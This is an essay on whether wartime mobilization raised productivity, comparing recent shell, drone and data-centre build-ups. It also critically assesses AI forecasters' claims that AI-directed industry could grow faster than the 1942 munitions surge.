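Field illustrates this point with the B-24 and B-29 bombers. The B-29 cost on average about three times as much as the B-24, but it flew further, carried more and had a pressurized cabin and an advanced system for aiming its guns. If one B-29 was worth three B-24s, the price of bombers had not really risen. If it was worth two, bombers had become 50 per cent more expensive, and measured productivity would be a third lower. Statisticians today value a car's new features partly by what they add to its cost, and they can check the result against what buyers will pay. That check was not possible for the B-29 because the government was the only buyer.

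### Gordon's case for a lasting gain

In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), Robert Gordon argues that the war permanently raised American productivity and helped bring about the fast growth of 1948 to 1973. He says firms learned to produce efficiently under pressure and, because "people do not forget," used those lessons to meet the postwar demand for civilian goods. He thinks the shipyards' experience applies to all of manufacturing, because nearly every part of it had made military equipment or components.

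Thompson's low estimates of forgetting support Gordon on this point. Field answers that most of the knowledge was specific to products that factories stopped making by the end of the war or soon after. A crew that had become very fast at building Liberty ships had nothing similar to build in 1947, and car makers had gone more than three years without making passenger cars. Some wartime innovations were useful only during shortages. For example, builders short of structural steel made roof supports from kiln-dried timber, but had little reason to do so once steel was available again.

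Field also notes that manufacturing TFP grew by about 1.5 per cent a year between 1949 and 1973, less than half its rate between 1929 and 1941. If manufacturers had learned lasting lessons from the war, he would expect faster growth after it. He concludes that the war held productivity growth back, but this assumes that the earlier pace would have continued. Growth might have slowed anyway after the unusually fast advances of the 1920s and 1930s.

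TFP in private business outside farming rose by about 1.3 per cent a year between 1941 and 1948. The gains came mainly from shops and wholesalers, railways, and electricity and gas companies, which had received little new capital during the war and had to manage with what they had. This resembles Ilzetzki's finding that aircraft plants improved most when they were short of capacity, although Field's data cannot show that shortage caused the gains.

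Ilzetzki found one sign of a lasting effect in the aircraft industry. Among plants that had used their capacity intensively, those that built 10 per cent more aircraft during the war had 1.3 per cent more growth in patents over the following decade, compared with less busy plants. The effect is small, and patents do not measure productivity.

### Replies to Field

Five scholars commented on Field's book in a symposium, and he replied in 2025. Peter Meyer raised the issue of workforce quality, since many wartime workers were new to factories. If inexperience made them less productive, the fall in TFP is weaker evidence of how well factories were organized. Field did not adjust for this. He replied that experienced men had lost much of their advantage, because their skills were in making products that factories no longer made.

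Vincent Geloso offered supporting evidence from Canada, and he and Jari Eloranta suggested comparisons with other countries. Field added American comparisons. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in manufacturing was lower in 1919 than in 1914. Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro found that the military build-ups for Korea and Vietnam and under President Reagan also reduced manufacturing productivity in their first years. These later build-ups were much smaller, but they make it less likely that the wartime fall was due only to price controls and poor data.

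David Mitch thought the book's main subject was the difficulty of mobilizing, more than its effects on the postwar economy. Hugh Rockoff suggested that success in the war gave Americans confidence that they could solve large problems, and Field accepts that this is possible but hard to test. Gordon did not accept Field's findings, and Field still describes him as a sceptic. Field says that his main conclusion does not depend on the fall in TFP. He argues that even if the metalworking and chemical industries became more efficient during the war, most of what they learned had no use afterwards.

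### War plants and regional growth

Jaworski and Yang (2025), in *Did War Mobilization Cause Aggregate and Regional Growth?*, compared American counties with and without new war plants to estimate the plants' lasting effects. Allowing for trade and migration between counties, they found that a war plant raised local productivity by about 10 per cent. They then used a model of the economy to calculate how much worse off Americans would have been without the plants.

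The welfare gain was 0.58 per cent nationwide, 0.82 per cent in the Northeast, 0.66 per cent in the Midwest, 0.51 per cent in the West and 0.28 per cent in the South. The older manufacturing regions gained most, and the plants also raised manufacturing's share of jobs most there, although the government had placed some plants in less industrial parts of the country.

These results fall between Gordon's and Field's positions. A 10 per cent local gain is evidence that some of the plants or skills stayed useful, but the national effect is far too small to explain the fast growth of the next 25 years. The model leaves out postwar investment and new technology, so it would miss any gains from them. Cullen and Fishback found that war spending did little for local retail sales or manufacturing earnings per person, which is also some reason for caution about the local gain, although they measured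 spending on war contracts, not new plants.

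## Shells, drones and data centres since 2022

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Ukraine's army was soon firing 25,000 to 40,000 artillery shells a week. In 2023 OSW, a Polish research institute, estimated that factories in the European Union could make at most 230,000 shells a year, enough for six to nine weeks of that fighting. Western governments then tried to multiply shell production without rationing steel or closing car factories. In the same years, Ukraine built a drone industry, and four American technology companies began a data-centre building programme that costs far more than either effort.

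### American shells

The standard howitzer shell in NATO armies is 155 millimetres in diameter. The US Army was producing about 14,000 a month when the war in Ukraine began and planned to reach 100,000 a month by October 2025. Altair, a Polish magazine, puts the investment at $4.5 billion. Output was 36,000 a month in March 2026, according to a report by the Pentagon's Inspector General summarized in Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026). An army spokesperson confirmed in July that the figure had not changed, according to Portal Obronny's *USA wydały miliardy na amunicję. Produkcja 155 mm wciąż daleko od celu*.

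One factory forges and machines a shell's hollow steel body, and another fills it with explosive and packs it. Other plants make the fuze and the propellant charge that fires the shell. The Inspector General identified the steel bodies as the stage that limited output.

| Plant making steel bodies | Planned per month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
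| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

The four plants made about 10,000 more shell bodies that month than the number of finished shells the army had, so later stages of production probably limited output too, unless some of the bodies went elsewhere.

The Mesquite plant cost the army $469 million. General Dynamics won the contract in late 2022 and proposed to make the M795 shell on machines adapted from those built for the M107, a shell from the 1950s. The machines were available at once. Military Times' *Manufacturing woes hamper US 155-mm ammo production* (2026) reports that officials knew the machines had never met American specifications and accepted the risk. The company began missing milestones within seven months. The plant opened in May 2024, but by March 2026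 it had not made one acceptable shell body. General Dynamics will now use its own money to finish the plant, which is meant to make 20,000 bodies a month. The army expects other suppliers to provide another 9,000 by December 2028, six years after the original contract.

Capacity to fill shells should grow sooner. The army hopes to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027, using new plants in Kansas and Arkansas and a modernized one in Iowa. *Army invests $635M in cutting-edge artillery ammunition production facility* (Chambers, 2025) describes a further large project in Iowa. Much of this capacity will stand idle unless the supply of shell bodies catches up. In November 2026 the army signed contracts worth up to $4.17 billion for construction at its own ammunition plants until 2031. Many of these plants date from the Second World War, according to UA.News' *The U.S. will invest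 more than $4 billion*.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Pentagon has no overall plan linking munitions production and funding to what the forces need (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon lacks ‘overarching plan’ for munitions production, watchdog warns*). Kuznets and his colleagues made a similar complaint about the services' programmes in 1942.

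### European shells

The European Commission, the EU's executive, said capacity had reached 1 million shells a year in January 2024, according to the news agency IANS. In March 2024 it allocated €500 million to 31 projects that, according to EUbusiness, were meant to raise capacity to 2 million by the end of 2025. In February 2026 the EU's defence commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, said Europe was producing more than 2 million a year, according to *EU produces more than 2 million shells per year*.

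These figures probably aren't all comparable, because OSW's estimate and the Commission's come from different counts. If they were, they would show European capacity rising almost ninefold in three years. The doubling between 2024 and 2026 is a safer measure, although it compares capacity with a politician's statement about production. Deliveries to Ukraine can't confirm the growth either, because European governments bought many of the shells outside the EU. The EU said it had met its goal of supplying 2 million large-calibre rounds in 2025. A Czech-led purchasing scheme alone delivered 1.8 million rounds that year, according to Großwald's *European Ammunition and Energetics Capacity* (2026), a running record of plants and contracts.

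Großwald finds that European firms have expanded the forging of shell bodies faster than the chemical industry that makes explosives and propellant. Poland's Nitro-Chem, one of the few plants in NATO that make TNT on a large scale, can produce about 10,000 tonnes a year. An M795 shell holds nearly 11 kilograms of explosive, so the plant's entire annual output would fill about 900,000 shells, but part of it goes to the US military. Armin Papperger, head of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, calls propellant powder "a strategic bottleneck" in PresseBox's *Rheinmetall and Romania jointly produce propellant powder*. The powder plant planned in Romania will cost more than €500 million.

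Rheinmetall's new factory at Unterlüß in northern Germany is the best-documented case of the delay between building a plant and delivering shells. Fiorenza's *Rheinmetall opens 155 mm artillery shell plant in Unterlüß* reports that test production began about 15 months after construction started. The company planned to make 25,000 shells in 2025, 140,000 in 2026 and up to 350,000 a year from 2027. The first shells for Ukraine, a consignment in the low tens of thousands, left the factory in July 2026, more than two years after construction began.

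Tests then held up sales. Papperger told investors in November 2026 that about 80,000 rounds at Unterlüß could not be sold until a pilot batch went ahead the following year, according to MarketBeat's *Rheinmetall Cuts 2030 Revenue Target as Project Delays and Naval Cancellation Bite*, an automated summary. The company also cut its planned capacity from as many as 1.5 million shells a year to between 1 and 1.1 million. It had first promised the higher figure for 2027, then for 2030. The smaller plan favours long-range rounds, which sell for more, and does not need another powder plant. *Germany's Rheinmetall cuts 2030 sales target after defense project setbacks* (News, 2026) adds that an explosion at a Spanish plant made the company more cautious.

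Manufacturers also hesitated because governments ordered too little. Kubilius said in December 2024 that Europe could not greatly expand output without long-term contracts, which were then missing (Diakonov, *EU to increase artillery shell production to 2 million in 2025*, 2024). In November 2026, France ordered 50,000 shells and paid the manufacturer, KNDS, to raise one plant's capacity from 60,000 to 150,000 a year by 2029 (Großwald, *France Orders KNDS to Raise 155mm Shell Output to 150,000 a Year*, 2026).

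### Ukrainian drones

Ukraine made very few small military drones before the invasion. In December 2023 President Volodymyr Zelensky promised that the country would make a million in 2024, and many people doubted him. Ukrainian officials later put that year's output at about 2.2 million.

Most of these are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers into a target using video from the drone's camera. An FPV drone has a light frame, four motors, a battery, a camera, a radio and an explosive charge, and costs roughly $500. A workshop can buy the parts and assemble them by hand, without a forge or a chemical plant. Hundreds of small firms entered the business, and the state simplified its approval rules and placed large orders. The defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, about 91 per cent of them from Ukrainian firms, according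 to UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026).

Estimates for the last two years differ widely:

| Who gives the figure | 2025 | 2026 | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent analysts | about 4 million | 5 to 6 million | Drones built, including naval ones |
| A Ukrainian serviceman | – | 8 to 9 million | Planned FPV drones |
| Zelensky | – | 10 million | Yearly output |
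| Deputy defence minister | – | 20 million | Possible output if allies pay |
| Defence ministry | 1 | almost 3.7 | Deliveries to the ministry in the same months of each year (2025 = 1) |

The analysts' estimates and the deputy minister's figure come from TechRadar's *Ukraine says allied billions could unleash the largest drone production*. Zelensky's figure comes from *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026). In June he had said that he expected Ukraine to make 10 million drones in 2026 and that it could make twice as many.

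The last row, from The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (2026), is the only one that counts deliveries. These rise much faster than the analysts' estimate of total output, possibly because the ministry's purchasing agency took over orders that army units and charities used to place themselves. The headline figure is also too high, since a rise to 3.7 times the earlier level is an increase of 270 per cent.

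Ukrainian officials say that a lack of money limits output, because the factories could make far more than the state can buy. Contracts in 2026 were 5.5 times their level in the same period of 2025, which the ministry attributes to support from foreign partners. But in October, €15.4 billion of the EU defence support available to Ukraine by the end of the year was still unused, so lack of funds cannot be the only obstacle.

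Imported parts are probably the tighter limit in the long run. Ukrainian firms still rely heavily on China for motors, batteries, magnets and electronics, and China has tightened export controls on drone parts since 2023. Ukraine has begun to make more of these parts itself, but a magnet or battery-cell factory takes far longer to set up than an assembly workshop.

### Data centres

The companies that run the largest data centres did not need government priority because they outbid other buyers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $150 billion on capital expenditure in 2022, according to their annual reports. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts their spending at $410 billion in 2025 and their plans for 2026, as of first-quarter earnings, at $725 billion. Amazon later raised its plan to about $220 billion,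 as Fortune reported in July, and Alphabet raised its own to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE, so the planned total is now above $725 billion.

These sums equal about 0.6 per cent of American GDP in 2022, 1.3 per cent in 2025 and 2.3 per cent in 2026. They overstate the companies' direct contribution to GDP. Some of the money builds data centres in other countries, and much of the rest goes on chips made in Taiwan and South Korea, which are imports and so do not count towards American GDP. The totals also include Amazon's warehouses and other spending that has little to do with AI.

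Some of the things this money buys take longer to supply than others. In 2024 the AI company xAI took 122 days to install a cluster of 100,000 processors in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, according to the chip designer Nvidia. It brought in gas turbines because the grid could not yet supply enough power.

Electricity supply is the slowest part of the data-centre expansion. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, estimated in 2024 that data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7 to 12 per cent by 2028. It also found that a typical power plant completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from its request for a grid connection to commercial operation. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his main problem was power, and that he might have chips in stock that he could not plug in.

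Memory chips are scarce for a different reason. Their manufacturers have a limited number of factories and have moved production towards the type that AI processors use. SK Hynix, the leading supplier of that type, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its output for 2026. Two months later Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand to supply larger customers. Supply is moving away from civilian buyers through prices and contracts instead of rationing. If memory prices rise, some of the increase in capital expenditure goes to higher prices instead of more chips.

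Construction workers are also in demand. Associated Builders and Contractors, an American trade group, estimated that the industry needed to attract about 350,000 extra workers in 2026. The group has an interest in stressing shortages, and its estimate covers all construction. But data centres compete with power stations and factories for the same electricians.

### The four build-ups on one scale

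The growth factors in the table are yearly averages. The shell and drone shares are rough estimates based on assumed prices of $4,000 a round and $500 a drone.

| | American shells | European shells | Ukrainian drones | Data centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2022–26 | 2024–26 | 2024–26 | 2022–26 |
| Annual growth factor | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 to 2.1 | 1.5 (1.8 in 2026) |
| Starting share of GDP | under 0.01% | about 0.02% | about 0.6% | 0.6% |
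| Lead time to new capacity | 3 to 6 years | 2 to 3 years | months | months to 5 years, depending on power |
| Who bears the cost | Taxpayers | Companies, then taxpayers | Ukrainian and allied taxpayers | Shareholders and lenders |

The lower drone factor uses the analysts' estimate for 2026 and the higher one uses Zelensky's. The growth factors for data centres are based on spending at current prices, while the others are based on numbers of units.

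All of these build-ups were much slower than the American munitions surge of 1942, when output more than quadrupled in a year. Their starting shares of the economy do not explain the differences in growth, since shells began with the smallest share and grew the slowest. A small industry can grow many times over without straining the economy, but only as fast as it can build and test its plants.

European manufacturers bear much of the early risk. Rheinmetall (2026) reported that sales rose 39 per cent in the first half of the year, while operating free cash flow, the cash left after investment, was minus €1.6 billion. The company attributes the negative cash flow to advance payments, larger stocks and continued spending on capacity, and Großwald sees it as the cost of expanding ahead of the customer. Before 1941, British and American manufacturers refused to take that risk until their governments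 paid for the factories.

The technology companies' capital expenditure cannot keep rising as a share of GDP at the 2026 pace for long. If it grew by another 77 per cent a year while nominal GDP grew by 5 per cent, it would reach almost 4 per cent of American GDP in 2027 and more than 6 per cent in 2028. The companies could not pay for that from present profits, so they would have to borrow much more from investors.

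### Simple products and specialized plants

Kubilius thinks weapon design explains much of the difference. In The Irish Times' *Europe is losing arms race and must abandon ‘haute couture’ missiles* (2026), he said European firms make "haute couture" weapons whose production is impossible to ramp up, while Ukrainian firms make "good enough" ones. He expected Ukraine to build about 700 Flamingo cruise missiles in 2026, and said the EU made fewer than 300 cruise missiles.

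American experience with complex munitions fits his argument. The contractor for a new tank shell had delivered 1.5 per cent of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026 (Peck, *Production delays snag the US Army’s new 120mm tank shell*, 2026). Large gun barrels come from a single American arsenal, and the army is asking new manufacturers to reach 10 barrels a month within three years (Military Times, *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand*, 2026).

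Artillery shells are not complex, but their output still grew slowly. The number of plants also matters. Four plants were to make all the American shell bodies, so the failure at Mesquite removed 30 per cent of the planned total. If a hundred workshops each make 1 per cent of the drones, one failure removes only 1 per cent. Shells must also meet stricter standards than drones. Armies test each batch before accepting it because a faulty shell can burst inside the gun and kill the crew, whereas a drone that fails to take off costs a few hundred dollars.

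Ukraine's workshops also depend on specialized plants, but most of these are in China and had spent years making motors and batteries for civilian drones, so Ukraine did not have to build them. The comparison with shells therefore exaggerates what small firms can do by themselves. Ukraine was also fighting for survival and accepted more failures than a peacetime army would.

Spending on data centres grew faster than shell production, even though data centres are complex and few companies make them. The buyers could pay more than anyone else, and a large chip industry already existed to supply them.

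Earlier orders matter for weapons too. *Ukraine, the US Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions*, a study from the US National Defense University, compared four American munitions after the invasion. Output rose most for those the armed services had put on contract before the invasion, even though Congress and the Pentagon quickly funded all kinds of expansion afterwards.

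## What writers on AI draw from the wartime record

Several writers on AI cite the war as a precedent and expect industry to grow at least as fast as American munitions output did in 1942 once AI can direct factories. Some of them expect much faster growth than anything seen in the 1940s.

### Claims about wartime conversion

Carl Shulman, who researches the long-term effects of AI, cited the wartime record on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023. When the host asked how AI could do much physical work with the few, fairly clumsy robots that exist, Shulman replied that American industry had "amazingly ramped up military production" over several years by converting civilian plants, without superhuman intelligence to manage each step.

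His example was the car industry, which makes more than 60 million vehicles a year, while robot makers produce only hundreds of thousands of robots. He estimated that car plants could make a billion human-sized robots a year from a similar mass of material to that used for cars. At 1.5 tonnes a car, that allows about 90 kilograms for each robot. If the industry grew tenfold, it would make 10 billion robots a year and be about a third the size of today's economy.

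The war record supports Shulman's claims about the size and timing of the surge better than his claims about converting existing factories. American car firms switched to making trucks, tanks and engines, but much of the growth came from new plants such as Willow Run.

The 2025 scenario forecast *AI 2027* relies on the same precedent. Its appendix describes how wartime governments converted car factories to make planes and tanks and moved raw materials from consumer goods to weapons. In the scenario, industry converts about five times as fast because superintelligent AI systems manage the process. *AI 2027* calls this a reasonable guess and very uncertain in a footnote. By the end of 2028, special economic zones with relaxed regulations are producing a million robots a month. According to The Economist's *Manufacturing’s ‘ChatGPT moment’ has arrived*, 4.7 million industrial robots were operating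 worldwide in 2024, so the zones would match that total in about five months.

Willow Run took three years to reach full production, so a fivefold speed-up would mean about seven months. Better management could have shortened some of the delays, but the steel dies alone took months to make. If Landon-Lane and Rockoff are right that munitions were late in 1941 mainly because factories take time to build, superhuman managers could not convert industry five times as fast unless they also built factories much faster.

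Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes a smaller claim. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he expects a "long-unseen mobilization of American industrial might" that raises American electricity production by tens of per cent by the end of the decade. His chapter summaries, published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024), forecast many trillions of dollars of spending on processors, data centres and power. He also thinks superintelligence will become the country's most important national defence project (Axios, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, 2024). A rise in electricity production of, say, 30 per cent in six years is about 4.5 per cent a year, far below wartime growth rates, so his forecast does not need the war as a precedent.

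### AI-directed workers and robot factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe a longer process in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. It begins after AI has automated most thinking work but before there are many capable robots. AI systems watch manual workers through phones and cameras, tell them what to do and plan the work of whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

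| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| Each worker gets closer to the best workers | about 2 times |
| Each firm gets closer to the best firms | about 3 times |
| Office workers move to manual work | about 2 times |
| Total | about 10 times |

No war economy came near this. Output per hour in American airframe plants tripled in 26 months, but that included the effect of better tools, and Field finds that productivity fell across American manufacturing. Experienced workers had to stop work to train newcomers during the war, a problem that AI might remove. But the best firms often have better machines as well as better instructions, and a steel mill with perfect instructions still needs ten times as much ore to make ten times as much steel. Shulman, who expects similar gains, says his estimate ignores the time needed to build new tools.

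In the next stage, robots replace the human workers and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the number of robots would take to double. One estimate uses American manufacturing, which added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of plant and equipment (the note misprints both as billions). At that rate, it would take about two years to add as much value as its plant and equipment are worth. They expect round-the-clock operation and AI management to cut this to a year or less.

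Their other method starts from the price of a robot. One that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 worth of work a year pays for itself in five months. But that price is based on factories spreading the cost of their buildings and machines over about ten years. If all the factories must double in one year, that cost is about ten times as high per robot. Allowing for this and for cheaper AI labour, they again get a doubling time of about a year. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

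They expect the stock to double faster as robots get cheaper, with the growth rate doubling after one to five doublings of the stock. The wartime evidence on learning suggests a slower pace. In the data that Lafond and colleagues collected, leaving out improvements that came with time alone, labour hours per unit would halve after about four and a half doublings of experience, and cost per unit after 17.

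### Binder's input-output estimate

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, calculates how fast an automated economy could grow without any such improvement. He assumes that AI can do all the work people do and that production methods otherwise stay as they were in 2017. He uses the American government's input-output tables for that year, which cover about 400 industries. Harrison used the same kind of table to count Soviet war workers. Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could rearm.

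The calculation, which Binder sets out in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, finds the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together if the economy reinvests everything it makes:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of each industry. Ax is what industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car, and Dx is what replaces worn-out plant. B gives the plant each industry needs per unit of output, so gBx is the new plant needed for output to grow at rate g.

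Suppose there is only one industry, and $100 worth of its machines makes $70 worth of new machines a year after paying for materials. If $10 of that replaces worn-out machines, the stock can grow by 60 per cent a year. In the real tables, each industry depends on the others, so Binder has to find one growth rate that all of them can sustain.

Binder estimates a growth rate of 0.56 a year, compounded continuously, so output doubles every 1.2 years. This includes the cost of the robots and computers that replace workers. If plants ran around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, output would double in a little under 11 months. Allowing for costlier mining, a switch away from fossil fuels and construction time brings the doubling time back to 1.2 years. If people also consume part of the output, the doubling time is about 2.2 years.

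A robot that costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks of continuous work. The whole economy takes far longer to double because it must also build the steelworks, power stations and factories that robots need.

The American economy now makes too few machines and too many consumer goods to grow at these rates. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, construction, machinery, metals, vehicles and electronics together rise from about 10 to about 62 per cent of output. The Soviet shift to war production was nearly as large, but it happened while the economy was collapsing.

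Binder therefore modelled the transition from today's economy separately, with consumption held at its present level. In the model, machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Electricity grows the slowest of the essential industries because it is already large and needs a lot of plant.

| Years until electricity output reaches | Plants run as now | Plants run around the clock |
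|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's level | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| 8 times | 7.7 | 4.9 |

These figures assume that new plant starts producing as soon as someone pays for it. With average delays of four to six months, the 2.4 years becomes about four. With a one-year delay and 30 per cent of output going to investment, it becomes almost seven.

### How the assumptions compare with the war

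| | Second World War | Binder's model |
|---|---|---|
| Extra labour | Unemployed people, people outside the labour force, workers from other industries | Robots and computers |
| Plant hours | Longer working weeks, but second shifts disappointed British planners | As now, or around the clock |
| Consumption | Down by a sixth in Britain, far more in the Soviet Union | Held at today's level |
| Existing civilian plant | Converted or run down | Reusing it saves a few months at most |
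| New products and methods | Many | None beyond automation |
| Allocation of materials | Rival agencies that made mistakes | A planner who makes none |

Shulman's argument and *AI 2027* both start from converting existing factories. Binder finds that conversion does little to speed up the whole economy, because much of America's capital is housing, which is of little use for making machines, and most of the rest makes things that people need. Conversion could still multiply robot output quickly, since the robot industry is tiny beside the car industry. The war shows the same difference, as munitions output grew far faster than the steel and power production behind it.

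Binder assumes a planner who knows what every industry needs, but the American government did not have its main system for allocating metals fully in force until mid-1943. He expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would raise prices and might reduce consumption in the early years. On the other hand, he assumes that no better designs or methods appear, and the war produced many of both.

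The American economy grew fastest during the war, at about 12 per cent a year, so the wartime record doesn't show that a whole economy could double in a year or two. The argument for yearly doubling depends on the tables and on the assumption that machines can replace workers everywhere.

### How far a priority sector can grow

For a single sector, the war is a much better guide. Suppose that a sector takes 2 per cent of GDP, and that a government or investors let it take 40 per cent. If GDP and prices don't change, its output can grow twentyfold. If the cost of each unit halves relative to other goods, the same 40 per cent buys 40 times the original quantity. In general,

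growth in quantity = (final share ÷ starting share) × growth of GDP ÷ change in relative unit cost

The sector then grows only as fast as the economy, unless its costs keep falling. How soon that happens depends on the pace:

| Output multiplies each year by | Years to grow 20-fold | Years to grow 40-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 3.4 |

American military spending rose from 2 per cent of national income in 1940 to 42 per cent in 1944, while real GDP rose by 59 per cent. The formula gives 21 × 1.59, or about 33-fold growth if relative costs did not change. Munitions output rose about 28-fold, but the comparison is inexact because military spending also covers soldiers' pay. The 33-fold figure is rough because a small error in the low starting share changes it a lot. Growth would be 45-fold if the share was 1.5 per cent and 27-fold if it was 2.5 per cent.

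The next year's figures also fit the formula. From 1943 to 1944 the US military share stayed at 42 per cent, while GDP grew by 7 per cent and munitions output by about a tenth. But the government was cutting some orders by then, so 42 per cent may not have been the most the US could manage. Britain reached 55 per cent, and the Soviet Union reached 61 per cent, which was more than its civilian economy could bear.

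A product can also keep growing after its sector has stopped, as British aircraft output did while factories made fewer tanks.

The four largest data-centre companies plan capital expenditure equal to about 2.3 per cent of American GDP in 2026. Spending would have to grow 17-fold to reach 40 per cent, but all private investment is only about 18 per cent of GDP. Without a cut in consumption or more money from abroad, data-centre spending could grow about eightfold at most, and only by displacing all other private investment, including new houses, factories and power lines. At the 2026 growth rate, it would reach that limit in about four years.

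Computing power could grow more than spending. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the computation AI chips provide per dollar doubles roughly every two years. If that continued, a sector with a fixed share of a slow-growing economy could still raise its computing output by about 40 per cent a year.

### Slow GDP growth and fast growth in one sector

Economists who expect AI to add little to growth often rely on the Baumol effect, the tendency of slow-growing services to take a rising share of spending and hold GDP growth down. Binder accepts that haircuts and childcare will become expensive compared with machines, and that measured GDP may grow far more slowly than machine output. But he argues that military power depends on how much a country builds, whatever the price, so a forecast of slow GDP growth is not evidence that a country cannot build large numbers of drones or robots.

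The war supports this, since no economist looking only at American or Soviet GDP would have guessed how many tanks either country was making.

The argument is weaker for a sector that depends on customers. Unlike wartime governments buying weapons, AI companies have to earn back what they spend. If their services become cheap and customers do not buy enough more of them to make up for it, revenue falls, leaving less money for new data centres. This is the ordinary Baumol effect, and it would then limit the priority sector itself. Aschenbrenner's national defence project would avoid the problem because the government would be the buyer. A race between companies would also avoid it, but only while investors accepted losses.

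The Baumol effect can also hold a sector back through its inputs. Data centres used 4.4 per cent of American electricity in 2023. If their share rose to 40 per cent and total supply stayed the same, they could use about nine times as much power, well short of a twentyfold increase. More efficient chips would do more computing with the same power, but increasing the supply would require new power stations.

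### What could still hold a sector back

Wartime factories could draw on people and machines from many other industries. A lathe that cut car parts could cut tank parts, and the Liberty shipyards taught newcomers to weld. Chips are much harder to make, and Shulman notes that ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print advanced chips, relies on suppliers whose parts nobody else makes. He thinks these suppliers would become cheaper and more efficient if they made 10 or 100 times as much, as happened with aircraft. But aircraft firms needed years of orders to achieve those gains.

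Sceptics also object that slow factory building and regulation could stretch the transition over decades, a view that Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes. Binder replies that Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and that robot crews working day and night could build other factories as quickly. However, his model gives all buildings the same delay, so a power station takes no longer than a warehouse. An American power plant has recently taken nearly five years, although an emergency government could speed up the approvals.

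Wartime governments could also ration goods and direct workers to particular jobs, which voters might not accept in peacetime. Compulsion may matter less than this suggests, since most British workers who moved to war industry early in the war went voluntarily. In *AI 2027*, very high pay attracts people to the special economic zones. Binder argues that regulation could not stop automation for long, because any state or country that banned it would lose the profits to its neighbours. But if companies get steel and electricity by paying more, everyone else pays more too. Wartime price controls and rationing spread that burden, and without them voters might turn against the build-up well before it reached 40 per cent of GDP.

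Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder answers this with the same arithmetic as the ceiling. If people still have to do one task in 20, output can grow twentyfold before more workers are needed, because everyone whose job is automated can move to the remaining task. This assumes that almost anyone can learn it, but in 1940 a shortage of skilled men left new British ordnance factories partly idle. If only half of all workers could do the remaining task, the limit would be tenfold.

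The most important difference from the war is that AI could supply labour, which Britain ran out of in 1943. Robots need maintenance and electricity, but no food, clothing or housing. Binder assumes each robot uses about one kilowatt, so 20 million running constantly would use a little over 4 per cent of American electricity, about as much as data centres used in 2023.

Abundant labour would help less if materials were the limit, as they were in wartime Japan. Binder expects ores to be plentiful enough, but he thinks that cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold and that switching to solar or nuclear power would slow growth.

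All of this also depends on AI that can do everything people can do. Binder writes that current systems are not close to that, and that nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. In the 1980s, General Motors tried to run a factory in Michigan almost entirely with robots. The Economist reports that the robots could not tell car models apart or fit bumpers properly, and the company eventually closed the plant. Binder thinks better control would solve such problems, since industrial arms have long been stronger and more precise than human arms. Until control improves, the first robots have to come from factories that depend on human workers, so a build-up that started today would face the same labour shortage as Britain did in 1943.
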